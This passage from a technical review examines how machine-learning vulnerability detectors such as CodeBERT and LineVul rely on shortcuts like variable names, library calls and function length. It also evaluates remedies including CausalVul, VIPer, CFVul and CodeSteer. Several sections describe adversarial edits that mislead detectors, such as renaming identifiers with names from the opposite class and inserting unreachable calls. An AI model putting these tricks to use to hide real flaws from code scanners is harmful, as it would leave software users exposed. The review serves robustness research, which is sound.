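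For GPT-4.1, restoration fixed 70% of the translations that obfuscation had broken and broke 8% of the translations that had survived it. Wen and colleagues subtract the second rate from the first and report a strongly positive net effect, but the second group contained far more programs, so restoration could have broken more translations than it fixed. Restoration can also preserve misleading names, as Guzmán Lorenzo found with Claude Opus 4.6.

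The results for GPT-4.1 suggest that strong models may need little help with obfuscated code. Some other scores are harder to interpret. One reasoning model scored 13 points higher on obfuscated programs than on the originals, so something besides its understanding of the code probably affected the results.

### Why random renaming can miss a shortcut

Rahman, Ceka and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection* that detectors can depend on variable names even when random renaming has little effect on them, as it did in Risse and Böhme's experiment. They counted how often each variable name occurred in flawed and in sound training functions. Then they gave flawed test functions common names that occurred only in sound training functions, and did the reverse for sound test functions.

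Renaming identifiers at random did not change the F1 scores of CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and UniXcoder on Devign, but lowered them by 2 to 4 points on Big-Vul. Renaming identifiers with names drawn from the five most common in the opposite class lowered the scores by 4 to 11 points on Devign and 11 to 20 points on Big-Vul.

To see why, suppose a simplified detector adds up the evidence from a buffer's name and from the rest of the code, then converts the total *z* into a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) that the function is vulnerable. The name `user_buf` adds 2 because it is common in vulnerable training functions, `out` subtracts 2 because it is common in safe ones, and an unchecked copy adds 1.

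| Name of the buffer | Evidence from name and code | Probability of "vulnerable" |
|---|---|---|
| `user_buf` | 2 + 1 = 3 | 95% |
| A random string | 0 + 1 = 1 | 73% |
| `out` | −2 + 1 = −1 | 27% |

The random name removes a clue, but the model can still answer correctly from the rest of the code. The name `out` adds evidence for the wrong answer, which outweighs the evidence from the rest of the code.

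One real example is an FFmpeg function that can fail to release memory it has reserved. CodeBERT gave it a 95% probability of being vulnerable. Renaming `s`, `nbits` and `inverse` to `out1`, `dst0` and `out0` lowered the probability to 23%. Choosing the new names requires knowing the correct label, so the experiment measures how much names can change a detector's prediction, not how often they mislead it in practice.

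Calls to library functions had an even stronger effect. Rahman and colleagues inserted calls that were common in the opposite class, behind a condition that is never true. On Big-Vul, this lowered F1 scores by 26 to 28 points, while random unreachable code lowered them by only 1 or 2. Calls that never run are irrelevant, but discarding all library function names would be a mistake because a call that does run may be the flaw. In the FFmpeg example, the researchers identify the calls that reserve and release memory as the core features.

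### Averaging over the names

Rahman and colleagues base their remedy, CausalVul, on a causal explanation of why names predict labels. A developer's experience or the type of project may influence both the names in the code and the chance of a flaw. For example, an inexperienced developer might often use the name `myvar` and also make more mistakes, so the name would predict flaws without causing them.

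An ordinary detector estimates P(*Y* | *X* = *x*), the probability of label *Y* for a function *x*, and this includes the name's association with flaws. CausalVul aims to estimate P(*Y* | do(*X* = *x*)). The "do" means that we imagine setting the code to *x* ourselves, so that the circumstances in which someone wrote it no longer matter. With *M* for the names and library calls, the formula is

P(*Y* | do(*X* = *x*)) = Σ P(*Y* | *X* = *x*, *M*) P(*M*)

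with the sum over all values of *M*. It considers the function together with each possible set of names and weights the results by how common those names are overall, not by how often they accompany this kind of function.

CausalVul approximates this in four steps:

1. An existing detector such as CodeBERT turns the function into a list of numbers, *r*, which mixes core features with names.
2. During training, CausalVul pairs each function with another that has the same label and shares some of its names or library calls but otherwise differs. It takes *M* from an early layer of the model, because early layers mostly represent surface features.
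3. A small network learns to predict the label from *r* and *M* together. Since *M* contains the shared names but not the original function's logic, the network should learn to get information about names from *M*.
4. To judge a new function, CausalVul combines its *r* with the *M* of 40 randomly chosen training functions. It averages the 40 predictions and picks the more probable label.

In the two-name example, suppose that `user_buf` and `out` are equally common, and that a length check before the copy changes the code's contribution from +1 to −1. The probabilities of "vulnerable" are then:

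| Function | With `user_buf` | With `out` | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the check | 95% | 27% | 61% |
| With the check | 73% | 5% | 39% |

The original detector labels both versions vulnerable if the buffer is called `user_buf` and both safe if it is called `out`. The average labels both correctly, whatever the buffer's name.

The example assumes that the detector keeps names and code completely separate. In CausalVul, *r* still contains the function's own names, and nothing prevents the network from using them. The formula also requires *M* to capture every way a developer's habits or the type of project affect the code. Layout and function length, for example, could still carry the same association.

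The table shows F1 scores before and after the remedy. CausalVul has several variants, and each figure is for the best one.

| Training and test data | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT | UniXcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devign, unchanged | 61% → 66% | 63% → 66% | 64% → 68% |
| Devign, names from the other class | 52% → 58% | 58% → 61% | 52% → 54% |
| Devign, calls from the other class | 52% → 62% | 47% → 52% | 35% → 57% |
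| Big-Vul, unchanged | 38% → 41% | 38% → 41% | 39% → 41% |
| Big-Vul, names from the other class | 22% → 23% | 26% → 30% | 19% → 22% |
| Trained on Devign, tested on Big-Vul | 11% → 13% | 11% → 11% | 10% → 12% |
| Trained on Big-Vul, tested on Devign | 8% → 18% | 10% → 14% | 7% → 21% |

The remedy gave some protection against misleading names, but on Big-Vul it recovered only a small part of the loss. One variant lowered GraphCodeBERT's score from 47% to 35% on Devign with misleading calls.

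The paper reports an improvement of up to 200% on unseen data, from 7% to 21%. But flagging every function in Devign would score about 63%, so even the improved detector was of little use there. On Big-Vul, flagging everything would score about 11%, close to the scores of the detectors trained on Devign.

The gains on Devign could also come partly from flagging more functions as vulnerable. CausalVul gave higher probabilities to vulnerable functions, but the published F1 scores do not show whether it also produced more false alarms.

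Rahman and colleagues did not compare CausalVul with training on randomly renamed code, which they considered too slow for large models. Risse and Böhme add that the tests used only the kinds of edit that CausalVul was designed to resist, so its resistance to other kinds is unknown.

### Do detectors respond to the right features?

Das and colleagues developed a framework called VIPer to check this more directly. They define spurious features as those that falsely correlate with the label, including names, formatting, and statements or dependencies between statements that have no effect on the flaw. They use precise rules to define the features that should matter for the ten most common flaw types in SARD. For example, one type of buffer overflow requires a program to write *n* bytes into a buffer with room for fewer than *n*.

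VIPer then makes two kinds of edit to flawed functions. Suppose a function copies 40 bytes into a 10-byte buffer. Reducing the buffer to 9 bytes or copying 41 preserves the flaw, so the detector should still raise an alarm. Enlarging the buffer to 40 bytes or copying only 10 removes the flaw, so the alarm should stop.

The researchers trained five detectors on SARD: the graph networks DeepWukong, ReVeal and DeepDFA, and the text-based LineVul and SySeVR. On average, only about 2% of the edits that preserved a flaw changed the prediction, but about 84% of the edits that removed a flaw also left the prediction unchanged. LineVul kept its prediction after every edit of both kinds, so its perfect stability when the flaw was preserved does not show whether it had recognised the flaw.

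The 84% may overstate the problem because Das and colleagues appear to have trained the detectors on the whole dataset, including the functions they later edited. The detectors may have memorised those functions, as may also have happened in Huang and colleagues' test on repaired versions.

Reformatting the code changed LineVul's precision and recall by less than one point, whereas replacing identifiers lowered its precision by 68 points. SARD's telltale function names would explain the drop if they were still in the data. But on Big-Vul, LineVul had relied heavily on layout. LineVul's shortcuts therefore depended on its training data, and a fix that works for one dataset may not work for another.

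### Cues that nobody has thought of

Placeholder names, edited training data and CausalVul all require someone to identify the cue first. Bian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating fix reversal*, show how easily researchers can overlook a cue such as function length. In PrimeVul's training data, 0.27% of the shortest fifth of functions are flawed, compared with 9.38% of the longest fifth. Ranking functions by length alone separates flawed from sound ones about as well as a trained CodeBERT.

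Length is reasonable evidence for deciding which functions to review first, because a long function has more room for mistakes. But it is misleading for judging repairs, since 81% of the repairs in the training data make the function longer. PairRank measures this effect as the share of pairs in which a detector gives the flawed version a higher probability of being vulnerable than the repaired one. CodeBERT, UniXcoder, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 all scored below the 50% expected from guessing.

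To test whether length was the cause, the researchers took 133 pairs in which the repaired version was longer and added unrelated comments to the flawed version until it was longer instead. PairRank rose from 12–28% to 59–91%, depending on the detector. The comments did not affect the flaw, so the detectors must have responded to the added text. Length might also explain why CodeBERT did worse than chance on VulnPatchPairs, although Bian and colleagues did not test that dataset.

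The best way to deal with unknown cues is to train a model on changes that should alter its verdict as well as changes that shouldn't. A flawed function and its repaired version usually have the same project, subject and style, and most of the same names. A model trained to rank one above the other cannot use anything they share to tell them apart, including shortcuts nobody has identified.

Bian and colleagues' method, CFVul, uses pairs this way and also corrects for length. During training, it gives the detector the same length value for both versions in a pair and rewards it for ranking the flawed one higher. When judging a new function, it replaces the function's real length with a range of typical lengths and averages the results, much as CausalVul does with names.

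CFVul reached a PairRank of 59.4% on PrimeVul, which was better than the other methods compared but not far above guessing. For repairs that lengthened the function by more than 15%, it raised CodeBERT's score from 25.8% to 48.4%. Training on pairs therefore helps with unknown cues, but repairs have regularities of their own, and length is probably not the only one. The models that Huang and colleagues trained on pairs also responded only weakly to repairs.

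Researchers can also direct a model towards the relevant code without training it. Rong, Yadavally and Nguyen (2026), in *Post-hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding*, asked four language models whether a program would produce a given result. Obfuscating the code lowered the models' accuracy by 6 to 12 percentage points. The paper's method, CodeSteer, traces back from the value the program prints through the statements that affect it, then increases the model's attention to those statements while the model works out its answer. This recovered much of the lost accuracy.

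CodeSteer doesn't need a list of shortcuts, but it needs a starting point for the trace. For a buffer overflow, that could be the statement that writes to memory. The starting point is less clear when the flaw is a missing permission check, because the relevant statement isn't in the code.
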